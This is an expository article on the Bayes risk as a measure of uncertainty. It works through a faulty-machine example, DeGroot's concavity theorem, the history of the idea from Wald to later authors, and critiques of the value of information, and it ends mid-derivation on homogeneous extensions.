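# Bayes risk as a measure of uncertainty

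## The least expected loss as a function of belief

In statistics and decision theory, the Bayes risk is the smallest expected loss that someone can achieve when acting without knowing the true state of the world. It depends on what that person believes. A doctor who is nearly sure of a diagnosis can expect to do little harm, while a doctor undecided between two diseases that need opposite treatments must expect to do more, even if they choose as well as possible. As a function of belief, the Bayes risk therefore measures the decision maker's uncertainty, and statisticians have studied it as such a measure since the 1960s. This function is also called the "uncertainty function" or "generalized entropy".

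A decision problem has a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and a set of actions. The loss function L(θ,a) gives the loss from taking action a when the state is θ; a negative loss is a gain. An action's loss vector lists its loss in each state. The decision maker's belief p is a probability distribution that assigns each state θ a probability p(θ). The expected loss of action a is the average of its losses weighted by these probabilities, Σ_θ p(θ)L(θ,a). This formula assumes that the choice of action does not affect which state is true.

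An action whose expected loss is the least available under p is a Bayes act for p. The Bayes risk is that least expected loss:

U(p) = infₐ Σ p(θ)L(θ,a)

The abbreviation "inf" stands for infimum, the largest number that is less than or equal to every expected loss. With finitely many actions, it is the minimum.

### A machine that may be faulty

Suppose a machine is faulty with probability p and sound with probability 1 − p. Since there are only two states, p specifies the whole belief. The owner can repair the machine, for a loss of 2 in either state, or leave it alone, for a loss of 10 if it is faulty and 0 if it is sound.

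| Action | Loss if faulty | Loss if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2 | 2 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 |

Repairing has expected loss 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2, whatever the belief. Leaving has expected loss 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p. The owner takes the smaller of the two, so

U(p) = min(2, 10p)

The two expected losses are equal when 10p = 2, so both acts are Bayes acts at p = 0.2. The Bayes act is to leave the machine when p is lower and to repair it when p is higher.

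The expected loss of leaving rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1, and the expected loss of repairing is 2 for every p. U is the smaller of the two, so it rises from 0 to 2 as p goes from 0 to 0.2, then stays at 2. Its graph never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points. This property is called concavity, and every Bayes risk has it.

At the right-hand edge of the graph, where p = 1, the owner is certain that the machine is faulty, yet U(1) = 2 because the owner still has to pay for the repair. The Bayes risk is the whole expected loss of the best action, so it can include loss that has nothing to do with uncertainty.

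The amount of uncertainty in a belief also depends on the decision at hand. Suppose a bystander only has to name the machine's state and loses 1 for a wrong answer. The bystander's Bayes risk is min(p, 1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. A fault probability of 0.1 therefore leaves the bystander with as much uncertainty as one of 0.9, while the owner's Bayes risk is 1 at 0.1 and 2 at 0.9.

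Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, define the least expected loss as an infimum, so that it makes sense whether or not a Bayes act exists. Suppose repairers of the machine charged 2.1, 2.01, 2.001 and so on, but never 2 itself. No repair would be the cheapest, and an owner with p = 0.5 would have no Bayes act, but U(0.5) would still be 2. They also show that choosing at random cannot lower the least expected loss. If an owner tosses a coin to decide between repairing the machine and leaving it, the expected loss is halfway between those of the two actions, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of them.

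### Experiments, and three meanings of "Bayes risk"

An experiment is an observation whose probabilities depend on the state, so its result can change the belief. Suppose the machine has a warning light that shows red or green when the owner presses a test button. It shows red with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound. An owner who starts at p = 0.2 will see red with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault is 0.16/0.24, or two thirds, after a red light and 0.04/0.76, or one in nineteen, after a green light.

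If the result is red, the owner's best choice is to repair the machine, with an expected loss of 2. If it is green, the best choice is to leave the machine alone, with an expected loss of 10/19, or about 0.53. Before pressing the button, the owner can therefore expect the test to reduce the Bayes risk, on average, from 2 to 0.24 × 2 + 0.76 × 10/19 = 0.88.

The literature attaches the term "Bayes risk" to three different quantities in this example. The first is U(p) itself, the least expected loss under a given belief, which is 2 at p = 0.2. This is the usage of *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (2018), where the Bayes risk is an infimum over the available loss vectors for any given weights on the states, and of *Proper-Composite Loss Functions in Arbitrary Dimensions* (2019), which adds that different loss functions can share one Bayes risk. (An owner with a further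 option that costs 3 in either state would never need it, and U would stay the same.)

Other writers use "Bayes risk" for the expected loss (here 0.88) that remains after an experiment when the decision maker responds optimally to each result. For example, in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, Xu (2020) reserves "generalized entropy" for the function of the belief and calls its conditional version, averaged over the results of an observation, the "Bayes risk".

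In the oldest statistical usage, the Bayes risk of a decision rule, good or bad, is its expected loss averaged over the prior, the belief held before the experiment. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) uses the term this way. Take the rule "repair on red, leave on green". If the machine is faulty, the rule's expected loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6; if it is sound, the expected loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The average over the prior is 3.6p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 3.4p. At p = 0.2 this is 0.88 again, because the rule is the best one for that prior. At p = 0.7 it is 2.58, and the owner would do better to ignore the light and always repair, for a loss of 2.

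Minimizing the average risk over all decision rules gives the expected loss that remains after the experiment. If the experiment is worthless, that loss is U(p). From here on, "Bayes risk" means U(p), the function of the belief. "Expected Bayes risk after the experiment" refers to what Xu means by the term, and "average risk" refers to the expected loss of one fixed rule.

### From Wald to DeGroot

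Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed most of the framework of states, actions and losses and published a first general version in 1939. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) described an experimenter who must choose how to gather observations and what to decide at the end. The risk of a decision function is its expected loss plus the expected cost of the observations. In one example, which closely resembles that of the machine, someone must accept or reject a lot of manufactured units without knowing what share is defective, and inspecting every unit costs too much.

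Wald called a decision function that minimizes the average risk under some prior a "Bayes solution". Wald thought that in many problems one cannot assume a prior exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. Wald's book includes Bayes solutions because of a theorem that holds under fairly weak conditions: if a decision function is not a Bayes solution for any prior, some Bayes solution is never worse and is better in at least one state.

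Wald's book contains the Bayes risk U, written as ρ₀. In a chapter on repeated observations, ρ₀(ξ) is the least expected loss of someone who has the prior ξ and must decide at once, and ρ(ξ) is the least risk of someone who may keep observing, where each observation adds a fixed amount to the risk. As long as ρ(ξ) is smaller than ρ₀(ξ), taking another observation is better than stopping. Wald used ρ₀ in this comparison to determine when sampling should stop.

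David Blackwell wanted to know when one experiment is better than another for every decision maker, whatever their losses. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he represented an experiment as a list of probability distributions, one for each state, and an action as a vector of its losses in each state. Repairing the machine is then the point (2, 2), and leaving it is the point (10, 0). Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called experiment X more informative than experiment Y if, for every set of actions, X makes attainable every vector of expected losses that Y does. A key step in his argument uses functions of the belief that are the minimum of finitely many linear functions, such as min(2, 10p). In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new and more general proof that this comparison agrees with another, in which X ranks above Y if adding noise to the results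 of X can reproduce Y.

Such a comparison leaves many pairs of experiments unranked, since different decision makers may prefer different ones. Dennis Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) instead gives each experiment a number. Lindley was concerned with experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His measure came from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which the uncertainty of a distribution is its entropy, −Σ p(θ) log p(θ). Lindley's information is the expected reduction in entropy from an experiment. For the machine at p = 0.2, the entropy is 0.50, and the warning light lowers it to 0.31 on average, a gain of 0.19. This calculation doesn't use the losses 2 and 10, so the light would carry the same information if repairs cost ten times as much.

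Morris DeGroot joined the two lines of work. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, considered an experimenter who wants to learn the value of an unknown parameter and whose knowledge at each stage takes the form of a probability distribution. DeGroot assumed that each such distribution carries some amount of uncertainty, expressed by a non-negative number. The rule that assigns the number is an uncertainty function. The information in an experiment is then the uncertainty before it minus the expected uncertainty after it. In symbols, if p_X is the belief after the result of experiment X,

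I(X,p;U) = U(p) − E[U(p_X)]

If U is the entropy, this is Lindley's measure. If U is the owner's Bayes risk, the information in the warning light is 2 − 0.88 = 1.12, which is also the most the owner should pay for the test.

DeGroot deliberately left the choice of uncertainty function open. He thought it would typically depend on how the experimenter means to use the knowledge, and that where the actions and losses are known, "presumably" the loss function would determine it. Most of his 1962 paper is about experiments performed one after another. He studies the rule of experimenting until the uncertainty has fallen to a level set in advance, which Lindley had examined only for entropy. He also studies which experiments to choose from a given stock, either to minimize the expected uncertainty after a fixed number of them or to reach a given level of uncertainty in the fewest experiments on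 average.

The difference in the definition is an average over results, and a single result can increase the Bayes risk. Suppose the owner starts at p = 0.05, where the Bayes risk is 0.5. A red light raises the probability of a fault to about 0.3 and the Bayes risk to 2, so the owner is more uncertain, in this sense, than before the test. But a red light is unlikely when p = 0.05, and the expected Bayes risk after the test is 0.37.

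Readers differ on how much DeGroot required of an uncertainty function. According to Bect and Zhu (2026), in *Uncertainty functionals revisited*, it must be zero whenever the belief is certain, and no experiment may raise it on average. In the summary of his own paper, DeGroot mentions only that the number is non-negative. The owner's Bayes risk, min(2, 10p), never goes up on average, but it equals 2 when the owner is certain of a fault, so it is an uncertainty function only on the looser reading. That reading is more convenient here because it includes every Bayes risk with non-negative losses.

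DeGroot's textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970) brought these ideas to a wider audience, and later authors often cite it for the concavity of the Bayes risk. DeGroot's later essay *Changes in Utility as Information* restated the theory in terms of utility, which is loss with the sign reversed. It also discussed a distinction that other authors had drawn between measures of information that depend only on beliefs and measures that also depend on utilities. DeGroot thought the distinction much less sharp than it looks, because measuring information requires choosing a function on the space of beliefs, and this amounts to choosing a utility function in some decision problem. Entropy, for example, is the least expected loss of a forecaster who announces a probability for each state and whose loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true state.

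### Later names

Grünwald and Dawid call the least expected loss "Bayes loss" when they define it, and then "generalized entropy" or "uncertainty function". They call it generalized entropy because it equals Shannon's entropy under logarithmic loss and other familiar quantities under other losses. For example, if the task is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, the Bayes act is to state the mean and the Bayes risk is the variance.

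Machine learning researchers have added a name from geometry, "support function". *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) lists it with "uncertainty function" and "Bayes risk" as synonyms for what the paper calls entropy. A support function describes a convex set by the position of the flat surfaces that touch it, and here the set is built from the loss vectors. Bect and Zhu write "uncertainty functional" because, with infinitely many states, a belief is no longer a short list of numbers. Their interest comes partly from the study of how uncertainty in a computer model's inputs affects its output, a field far from Wald's inspection problem. Analysts in that field have long ranked each input by how much learning its value would reduce the variance of the output, on average. This is DeGroot's definition of information with variance as the uncertainty function.

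## Why the Bayes risk is concave, and when it is not

Every Bayes risk is concave, whatever losses it comes from. To see why, take two beliefs p and q and mix them into a third, r = λp + (1 − λ)q, with λ between 0 and 1. The expected loss of a single action is linear in the belief, so its value at r is the same mixture of its values at p and q. Under p no action has an expected loss below U(p), and under q none has one below U(q). For any action a, therefore,

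Σ r(θ)L(θ,a) = λ Σ p(θ)L(θ,a) + (1 − λ) Σ q(θ)L(θ,a) ≥ λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q)

The right-hand side is the same for every action, so it is also a lower bound on the least expected loss at r:

U(r) ≥ λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q)

This is the definition of concavity. (For weights on the states that need not sum to one, the same steps give a related property, superadditivity.)

The inequality means that learning more before acting does not raise the expected loss on average. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two workshops supplies the owner's machine. A tenth of the first workshop's machines are faulty, and half of the second's are. An owner who sees the coin leaves a machine from the first workshop alone, with an expected loss of 1, and repairs one from the second, with a loss of 2, so the average is 1.5. An owner who does not see the coin faces a fault probability of 0.3 and repairs the machine, for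 a loss of 2. This loss is higher because the owner has to use the same action for both workshops.

### DeGroot's theorem

The coin is a simple experiment, and seeing it cannot raise the owner's expected loss. In 1962, DeGroot proved more generally that the information I(X,p;U) is non-negative for every experiment X and every prior p exactly when the uncertainty function U is concave. The theorem applies to any function of the belief, whether or not it comes from a decision problem.

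Assume first that U is concave. Let P(x) be the overall probability of result x, and let pₓ be the belief after it. By Bayes' rule, pₓ(θ) = p(θ)P(x|θ)/P(x). Multiplying by P(x) and adding up over all the results gives

Σₓ P(x)pₓ(θ) = p(θ) Σₓ P(x|θ) = p(θ)

The prior p is the average of the possible posteriors pₓ, weighted by the probabilities P(x) of the experiment's outcomes. Since U is concave, its value at this average is at least the average of its values at the posteriors, so U(p) ≥ Σₓ P(x)U(pₓ). The information from the experiment is the difference between the two sides and is therefore non-negative.

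For the converse, suppose that no experiment has negative information. For any beliefs q and r and any λ, let the prior be p = λq + (1 − λ)r. Consider an experiment with two results. In state θ, the first result has probability λq(θ)/p(θ) and the second has probability (1 − λ)r(θ)/p(θ). These add up to one in every state that the prior allows. The first result has overall probability Σ p(θ) × λq(θ)/p(θ) = λ, and by Bayes' rule it changes the belief from p to q. Likewise, the second result has probability 1 − λ and changes the belief to r. Since this experiment cannot have negative information, U(p) ≥ λU(q) + (1 − λ)U(r). Because q, r and λ were arbitrary, U is concave.

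The converse rules out some measures that look sensible. The bystander who has to name the machine's state has a Bayes risk of min(p, 1 − p), the probability of a wrong answer. Squaring this number to play down small doubts gives a measure that is still zero at certainty and highest at p = 0.5, but is not concave. Take p = 0.25 and a test that detects every fault but gives a false alarm on a third of sound machines. An alarm has probability 0.5 and raises the fault probability to 0.5; no alarm lowers it to zero. The squared measure is 0.0625 before the test and either 0.25 or 0 after it, which averages 0.125, so by this measure a useful test doubles the uncertainty on average.

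Later writers made concavity part of the definition. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, calls a function of the belief an uncertainty function only if it is non-negative, continuous and concave. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* credits DeGroot with a criterion for comparing two experiments that likewise considers only concave functions.

Philosophers know the result for decision problems as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected utility should never turn down free evidence. Frank Ramsey had drafted an early version decades before, but it was not published until 1990.

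### One test at two priors

Suppose the owner can use a test that is positive for 90% of faulty machines and 20% of sound ones. The table shows the outcome for an owner who starts at p = 0.2 and another who starts at p = 0.05.

| Prior | Result | Probability of result | Fault probability after it | Bayes act | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Positive | 0.34 | 0.53 | Repair | 2 |
| 0.2 | Negative | 0.66 | 0.03 | Leave | 0.30 |
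| 0.05 | Positive | 0.235 | 0.19 | Leave | 1.91 |
| 0.05 | Negative | 0.765 | 0.007 | Leave | 0.07 |

At p = 0.2 the Bayes risk is 2 before the test, and its expected value after the test is 0.34 × 2 + 0.66 × 0.30 = 0.88. (The warning light happens to give the same figure. It misses more faults than the test but leads to fewer needless repairs.)

At p = 0.05, a positive result raises the Bayes risk from 0.5 to 1.91, much as a red light did. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* calls such results "common to our experience". A negative result lowers the risk to 0.07. The average over the two results is 0.235 × 1.91 + 0.765 × 0.07, which is 0.5 apart from rounding error.

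The test is worth nothing at p = 0.05 because the owner leaves the machine alone whatever the result. Even a positive result raises the fault probability only to 0.19, just below the 0.2 at which repair becomes worthwhile. Both possible beliefs after the test lie on the same straight segment of the graph of U, and they average to 0.05, so the expected value of U after the test equals its value before the test.

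It is easy to find the priors at which the test does have value. An owner who repairs after a positive result and otherwise leaves the machine alone has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 if it is sound. Averaged over the prior, this is 0.4 + 2.4p. The expected Bayes risk after the test is then

min(10p, 0.4 + 2.4p, 2)

The middle term is smallest when p is between 1/19 and 2/3. Below that range the owner should leave the machine alone even after a positive result, and above it the owner should repair even after a negative one.

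Other uncertainty functions give the test some value at p = 0.05. Shannon's entropy, for instance, falls from 0.199 to an expected 0.145. Its graph has no straight stretches, so any test that can change the belief lowers the expected entropy.

### Expected loss and its critics

The Bayes risk U is always concave because it is a minimum of linear functions, but it may not describe a given person's situation. The argument that information never hurts assumes that people judge actions by their expected loss, which is linear in the probabilities, and that the loss from an action in a given state does not depend on what anyone believes. It also assumes that the experiment is free, that it changes neither the available actions nor the probabilities of the states, and that its user revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each of these assumptions has known exceptions.

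Linearity in the probabilities depends on a condition called independence, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced. Suppose someone prefers lottery B to lottery A. Independence requires that they also prefer "B with some probability, otherwise C" to "A with the same probability, otherwise C", whatever C is. If they can also compare any two lotteries, and their preferences are transitive and continuous, independence implies that they maximize expected utility.

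Many people's choices violate the independence axiom. Let A be a 10/11 chance of five million dollars, and let B be one million dollars for certain. Someone may well prefer B to A, yet prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million, even though these last two options are an 11% chance of A and an 11% chance of B. The French economist Maurice Allais made choices of this kind famous.

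Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that such a person will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose that an event with probability 0.11 has to occur before there is any prize. The person can choose between A and B now, or first find out whether the event has occurred. If they choose now, they take A, because they prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If they find out first and the event has occurred, they will take the certain million. They foresee that accepting the information would therefore give them an 11% chance of one million, which they like less, so they refuse it. Wakker showed that every violation of independence leads to some situation of this kind.

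Wakker's argument assumes that people can predict their later choices, but not that they approve of them. Assuming that they always approve in advance would be more or less equivalent to assuming independence, and the argument would then have no force.

The result is only that some such situation exists, and small changes to the set-up can remove the aversion. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that in this set-up a single event determines whether either prize is available. Suppose instead that the availability of A and B depends on separate draws, each with probability 0.11. Someone who learns both results before choosing has about a 21% chance of finding at least one prize available, so they have a good reason to want the information.

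Kelsey, another of the commentators, noted that the information in Wakker's example is worthless to someone who maximizes expected utility, because they would choose the same prize either way, like the owner at p = 0.05. Kelsey also suggested that expected utility gives information no value at all, but that is true only in examples like Wakker's. At p = 0.2, the machine test is worth 1.12.

The aversion also requires that the information be incomplete. In Wakker's example, someone who learns that the event has occurred still does not know whether A would pay out. Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, studied people who may violate independence but who value a prize without regard to what else they might have won. Schlee proved that such people never refuse perfect information, in any decision problem, if and only if they obey a weak dominance condition: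 replacing the prize in each state with one at least as good never makes a lottery worse. Dominance is sufficient because someone who knows the state can pick the best prize for it, and so does at least as well in every state as with any action chosen beforehand. In Wakker's example, a person who knew everything would take the five million whenever A would pay and the one million when only B would. Schlee thought this somewhat weakened Wakker's objection, although most real tests are imperfect.

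A related problem arises when a person's uncertainty is represented by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that it can then be better to ignore information. One reason is dilation, in which an observation widens the range of probabilities a person considers possible.

Suppose the owner knows that the fault probability is exactly 0.1, and the machine has a lamp that is always either red or green. In some machines, red means faulty and green means sound. In the others, the factory reversed the wires. The owner knows that the wiring is independent of faults but not how common the reversed wiring is, and chooses the decision rule that minimizes the worst expected loss over all possible frequencies of reversed wiring.

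Before looking at the lamp, the owner leaves the machine alone, with an expected loss of 1. If the lamp then shows red, the fault probability could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the wiring. Leaving the machine alone could now have an expected loss of 10, so the owner repairs it, for a loss of 2. The same is true if the lamp shows green, so the owner knows in advance that looking will raise the loss from 1 to 2. An owner with a definite probability for the reversed wiring would not have this problem. If that probability were one half, for instance, the fault probability would stay at 0.1 whichever colour the lamp showed.

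People can avoid this problem by making a plan before the information arrives and keeping to it. The owner would decide to leave the machine alone whatever the lamp shows, and Wakker's chooser would decide on A and take it even after learning that the event had occurred. Schlee reports that the economist Mark Machina answered Wakker in a similar way, arguing that people who violate independence need not refuse information if their later choices can depend on risks they have already run. An odd consequence is that two people could face the same choice between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of five million, and decide differently only because one of them had earlier faced an 89% risk of getting nothing.

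A more common response is to redescribe the outcomes. Someone who takes A and loses has passed up a certain million and may regret it bitterly, while someone who loses on a 10% chance has much less to regret. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes, the two preferences may not violate independence. LaValle, commenting on Wakker's paper, thought that most of the temptation to violate independence comes from badly defined outcomes. LaValle also warned that without independence, one can no longer cut off a decision tree at a convenient point and summarize the rest in a single value, so a careful person would have to plan for everything in the future that matters to them.

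Wakker's reply to the commentators was sympathetic to redescribing outcomes but acknowledged another of Machina's objections, that outcomes defined so finely become impossible to work with. Redescription also risks circularity, because if every violation of independence is evidence that someone left something out of the outcomes, no behaviour could count against independence. Wakker saw this and allowed that readers might take the original paper less as an argument for independence than as a proposal for how to set up decision theory.

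### Beliefs that hurt

The most extreme form of redescription makes the belief itself part of the outcome. The loss from a faulty machine is 10 whether or not its owner worried about it, but in medicine the worry may be a large part of the loss. Kelsey imagined someone who may have a gene that causes death at about the age of 40. A test would show whether they have the gene, but they might decline it so as not to spend the years until then knowing they will die young. If the result could not change anything they did, the value of the test under the standard theory would be exactly zero.

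Dread can make the value of a test negative. Suppose that believing one has the gene with probability p brings a loss of 4p². This function is convex, so the dread grows faster as p approaches 1. At p = 0.5 the loss is 1. After the test it is either 4 or 0, which is 2 on average, so it makes sense to refuse the test. For someone else the loss might be 4√p, which rises steeply at first and then more slowly. At p = 0.5, that person loses 2.83 without the test and 2 on average with it, and should take it.

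Wakker replied to Kelsey that one should be indifferent to the test if its result affected no future action or utility. He added that Kelsey's example seemed to involve a change in utilities. On that view, the description of the outcome should include the dread.

Economists have built models of this kind since the early 1980s. Eliaz and Spiegler (2004), in *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?*, describe one by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy in which a physician must decide whether to reveal a patient's condition. Some patients want their beliefs to change as little as possible, while others want the opposite. People do behave in ways that motivate such models. Eliaz and Spiegler cite research by Lerman and colleagues in which more than two in five people who had given blood for a genetic test relevant to their breast cancer risk declined to hear the result.

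But Eliaz and Spiegler found a limit to what putting beliefs into the outcomes can explain. If people judge a test by the expected utility of the beliefs it may lead to, and revise those beliefs by Bayes' rule, their choices among tests do not reveal what they are afraid of. For example, one person may dread having the gene, with a loss of 4p², while another dreads not having it, with a loss of 4(1 − p)². The two losses differ by 4 − 8p, which is linear in p. Since the beliefs after any test average back to the prior, the expected value of a linear function is the same for every test. The two people therefore rank all tests in the same order, although they hope for opposite results.

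The model also rules out a pattern that seems natural, in which patients want more accurate tests when they are nearly sure they are healthy but avoid them when they are nearly sure they are ill. Suppose a patient would refuse a conclusive test at a 95% probability of illness. At 5%, the same patient must choose between the conclusive test and a slightly less accurate one, which never misses the illness but gives just enough false positives that a positive result means a 95% probability of illness. Taking the conclusive test is equivalent to taking the less accurate test and then, if it is positive, a conclusive one. The patient would refuse that second test, so at 5% the patient should prefer the less accurate test, contrary to the pattern.

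Models like Caplin and Leahy's can still explain why someone refuses a test at one prior, but they run into difficulty when a single utility function has to account for the same person's choices at every prior. Eliaz and Spiegler saw three ways to keep the idea that people care about their beliefs: give up expected utility, let utility depend on the prior as well as on the later belief, or, the option they favoured, give up Bayes' rule.

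Redescription also makes it hard to separate good reasons from bad ones. In Kelsey's example, someone holds a ticket in a lottery with several stages, and the overall odds happen to equal their lucky number. News of the first stage would change the odds, so the holder declines to hear it. Kelsey thought that a theory of rational choice should exclude such behaviour. But once outcomes include beliefs, the theory can allow for a preference for lucky numbers as easily as for the dread of an early death.

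### Insurers and strained machines

Information can also do harm by changing what other people will offer. In one of Kelsey's examples, a person refuses a cancer test because a positive result would make it impossible to buy medical insurance. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who analysed how public information can destroy opportunities to share risk.

As a numerical example, suppose that repairs are impossible and that one machine in five is faulty. A breakdown costs an owner 10 in money, which is most of what the owner has, so it counts as a loss of 20. Losing 2 in money counts as a loss of only 2. While nobody knows which machines are faulty, an insurer can cover each one for a premium of 2 and break even. All the owners buy cover, and each has a loss of 2.

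Now suppose a free and perfect test reveals the state of every machine before anyone signs a contract. The owners of sound machines need no insurance and lose nothing. The owners of faulty ones must pay 10 for cover, which hurts as much as a loss of 20. Before the test, each owner's expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, twice what it would be without the test.

An owner who could take the test in secret would gain from it. They would buy cover, at a price of 2, only if the machine was faulty, so their expected loss would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. But if the insurer learns that owners have private results, it will realize that only those with faulty machines are buying, and it will have to charge 10. The expected loss is then 4 again, even though the insurer has not seen any results.

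An experiment can also do harm when only one person is involved, if it affects the state. Suppose that the test with 90% detection strains the machine and breaks one sound machine in twenty before giving its reading. For an owner who starts at p = 0.05, the fault probability rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. If the owner acts on the result, the expected loss is 0.4 + 2.4 × 0.0975 = 0.63, compared with 0.5 without the test. Game theorists often contrast decisions involving several people with one-person decisions, in which the decision-maker can always ignore unwelcome information. Ignoring the result does not help here, because the test may already have broken the machine, and leaving it alone now has an expected loss of 0.975.

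One can handle these cases by treating "test" and "no test" as two separate decision problems, each with its own losses and probabilities. Each problem has a concave Bayes risk. But DeGroot's formula compares values of one function U at different beliefs, whereas the owner now has to compare two functions. To value the test, the owner needs to know how the insurer or the machine will respond, which is not in the prior or the original table of losses.

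### Costly and misread results

The simplest exception is a test that costs money. This cost is easy to handle because we can subtract it from the information without changing U. At p = 0.05, the machine test is worth nothing, so it isn't worth buying at any price.

An owner who misinterprets the result can be worse off with the test than without it. Suppose an owner at p = 0.05 sees a positive result, remembers that the test detects 90% of faults, and concludes that the machine is 90% likely to be faulty. The correct probability is 19%. This owner repairs the machine after every positive result and so has an average risk of 0.4 + 2.4 × 0.05 = 0.52, slightly more than the 0.5 without the test. The mistake increases the risk by more when faults are rarer. At p = 0.01, the owner's average risk is 0.424 with the test and only 0.1 without it.

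People who know that they make such mistakes have a reason to avoid the test. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's argument assumes people are certain they will update by conditionalization, which means adopting the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes. Neth argues that there are good reasons to be uncertain about this, and that someone who is uncertain can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information. The owner at p = 0.05 is a simple example. The test is worth nothing to them if they update correctly, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance of misreading a positive result makes taking it worse than skipping it. At p = 0.2, the test is still worth taking despite a small chance of error.

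Someone may also update correctly and still act against their present wishes. Eliaz and Spiegler mention models by Carrillo and Mariotti and by Bénabou and Tirole in which people who lack self-control avoid information to discipline their future selves.

A defender of Good's theorem can reply that these people are choosing whether to inform a later self, rather than their present self, and that this later self may reason badly or want different things, so they have to predict its reactions as they would anyone else's. This reply saves the theorem but limits its use to an actual person. An owner who may respond badly to a result has to compare U(p) with the average risk of the rule they will actually follow, not with the expected Bayes risk after the experiment.

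## Homogeneity and the set of available losses

The probabilities in a belief add up to one, but the formula for the Bayes risk works just as well without this restriction. Give each state θ any non-negative weight m(θ), and define

U⁺(m) = infₐ Σ m(θ)L(θ,a)

This is the homogeneous extension of U. If the weights are counts, it is the smallest total loss when every item must be treated alike. Suppose someone owns 100 machines, 20 faulty and 80 sound, but cannot tell which are which and has to treat them all the same way. Repairing them all costs 200, and so does leaving them all alone, so U⁺(20, 80) = 200. (Weights and loss vectors here list the faulty state first.) For f faulty and s sound machines, U⁺(f, s) = min(2f + 2s, 10f).

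Multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the total loss from every action by c, and therefore the least of these totals too:

U⁺(cm) = cU⁺(m)

This property is called homogeneity. An owner with twice as many machines in the same proportions has the same Bayes acts and loses twice as much.

U and its extension U⁺ determine each other. If the weights m have a positive total M, then m/M is a belief, and U⁺(m) = M × U(m/M). Restricting U⁺ to weights that sum to one gives back U. Williamson (2014), in *The Geometry of Losses*, recommends defining the Bayes risk on all non-negative weights from the start.

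Replacing the probabilities in Shannon's −Σ p(θ) log p(θ) with weights m(θ) does not give a homogeneous function. The correct extension is −Σ m(θ) log(m(θ)/M), where M is the total weight.

### Adding weights instead of averaging beliefs

For a homogeneous function, concavity is equivalent to superadditivity:

U⁺(m + n) ≥ U⁺(m) + U⁺(n)

If U⁺ is concave, its value halfway between m and n is at least the average of its values there. Doubling both sides gives superadditivity, because homogeneity turns 2U⁺(½m + ½n) into U⁺(m + n). Conversely, if U⁺ is superadditive, then

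U⁺(λm + (1 − λ)n) ≥ U⁺(λm) + U⁺((1 − λ)n) = λU⁺(m) + (1 − λ)U⁺(n)

which is concavity. The second step needs homogeneity. With a single state, the function m² is superadditive but not concave.

In terms of counts, superadditivity means that sorting machines into batches cannot increase the total loss. With 100 machines from each of the two workshops described earlier, the total loss is 100 + 200 = 300 if the owner can tell the batches apart, and 400 if not.

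The same idea simplifies the calculation for an experiment. The earlier test is positive for 90% of faulty machines and 20% of sound ones, and the prior probability of a fault is p = 0.2. A machine is faulty and tests positive with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and is sound and tests positive with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. These two probabilities are the joint weights for a positive result.

| Result | Joint weights | Repair | Leave | U⁺ |
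|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (0.18, 0.16) | 0.68 | 1.80 | 0.68 |
| Negative | (0.02, 0.64) | 1.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The expected Bayes risk after the test is 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.88, as before. The earlier calculation divided the joint weights by each result's probability to find the new belief, then multiplied the Bayes risk of that belief by the same probability. The two steps cancel by homogeneity, since P(x)U(pₓ) = U⁺(P(x)pₓ) and P(x)pₓ(θ) is the joint weight p(θ)P(x|θ).

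Half of DeGroot's theorem now follows from superadditivity. The joint weights for all the results add up to the prior, so the expected Bayes risk after an experiment is at most U(p). The two are equal if a single action is a Bayes act after every result. For this test at p = 0.05, leaving the machine alone is such an action.

### Loss vectors as slopes

Write m·v for Σ m(θ)v(θ), the total loss when the weights are m and the loss vector is v. A vector v is a supergradient of U⁺ at m if, for all weights n,

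U⁺(n) ≤ U⁺(m) + v·(n − m)

If v is the loss vector of a Bayes act for m, then v is a supergradient of U⁺ at m. Since v·m = U⁺(m), the right-hand side of the supergradient inequality, U⁺(m) + v·(n − m), equals v·n, the total loss from using the same act when the weights are n. This cannot be less than U⁺(n), the smallest total loss available for those weights.

A version of Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions says that any supergradient v at m satisfies

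U⁺(m) = m·v

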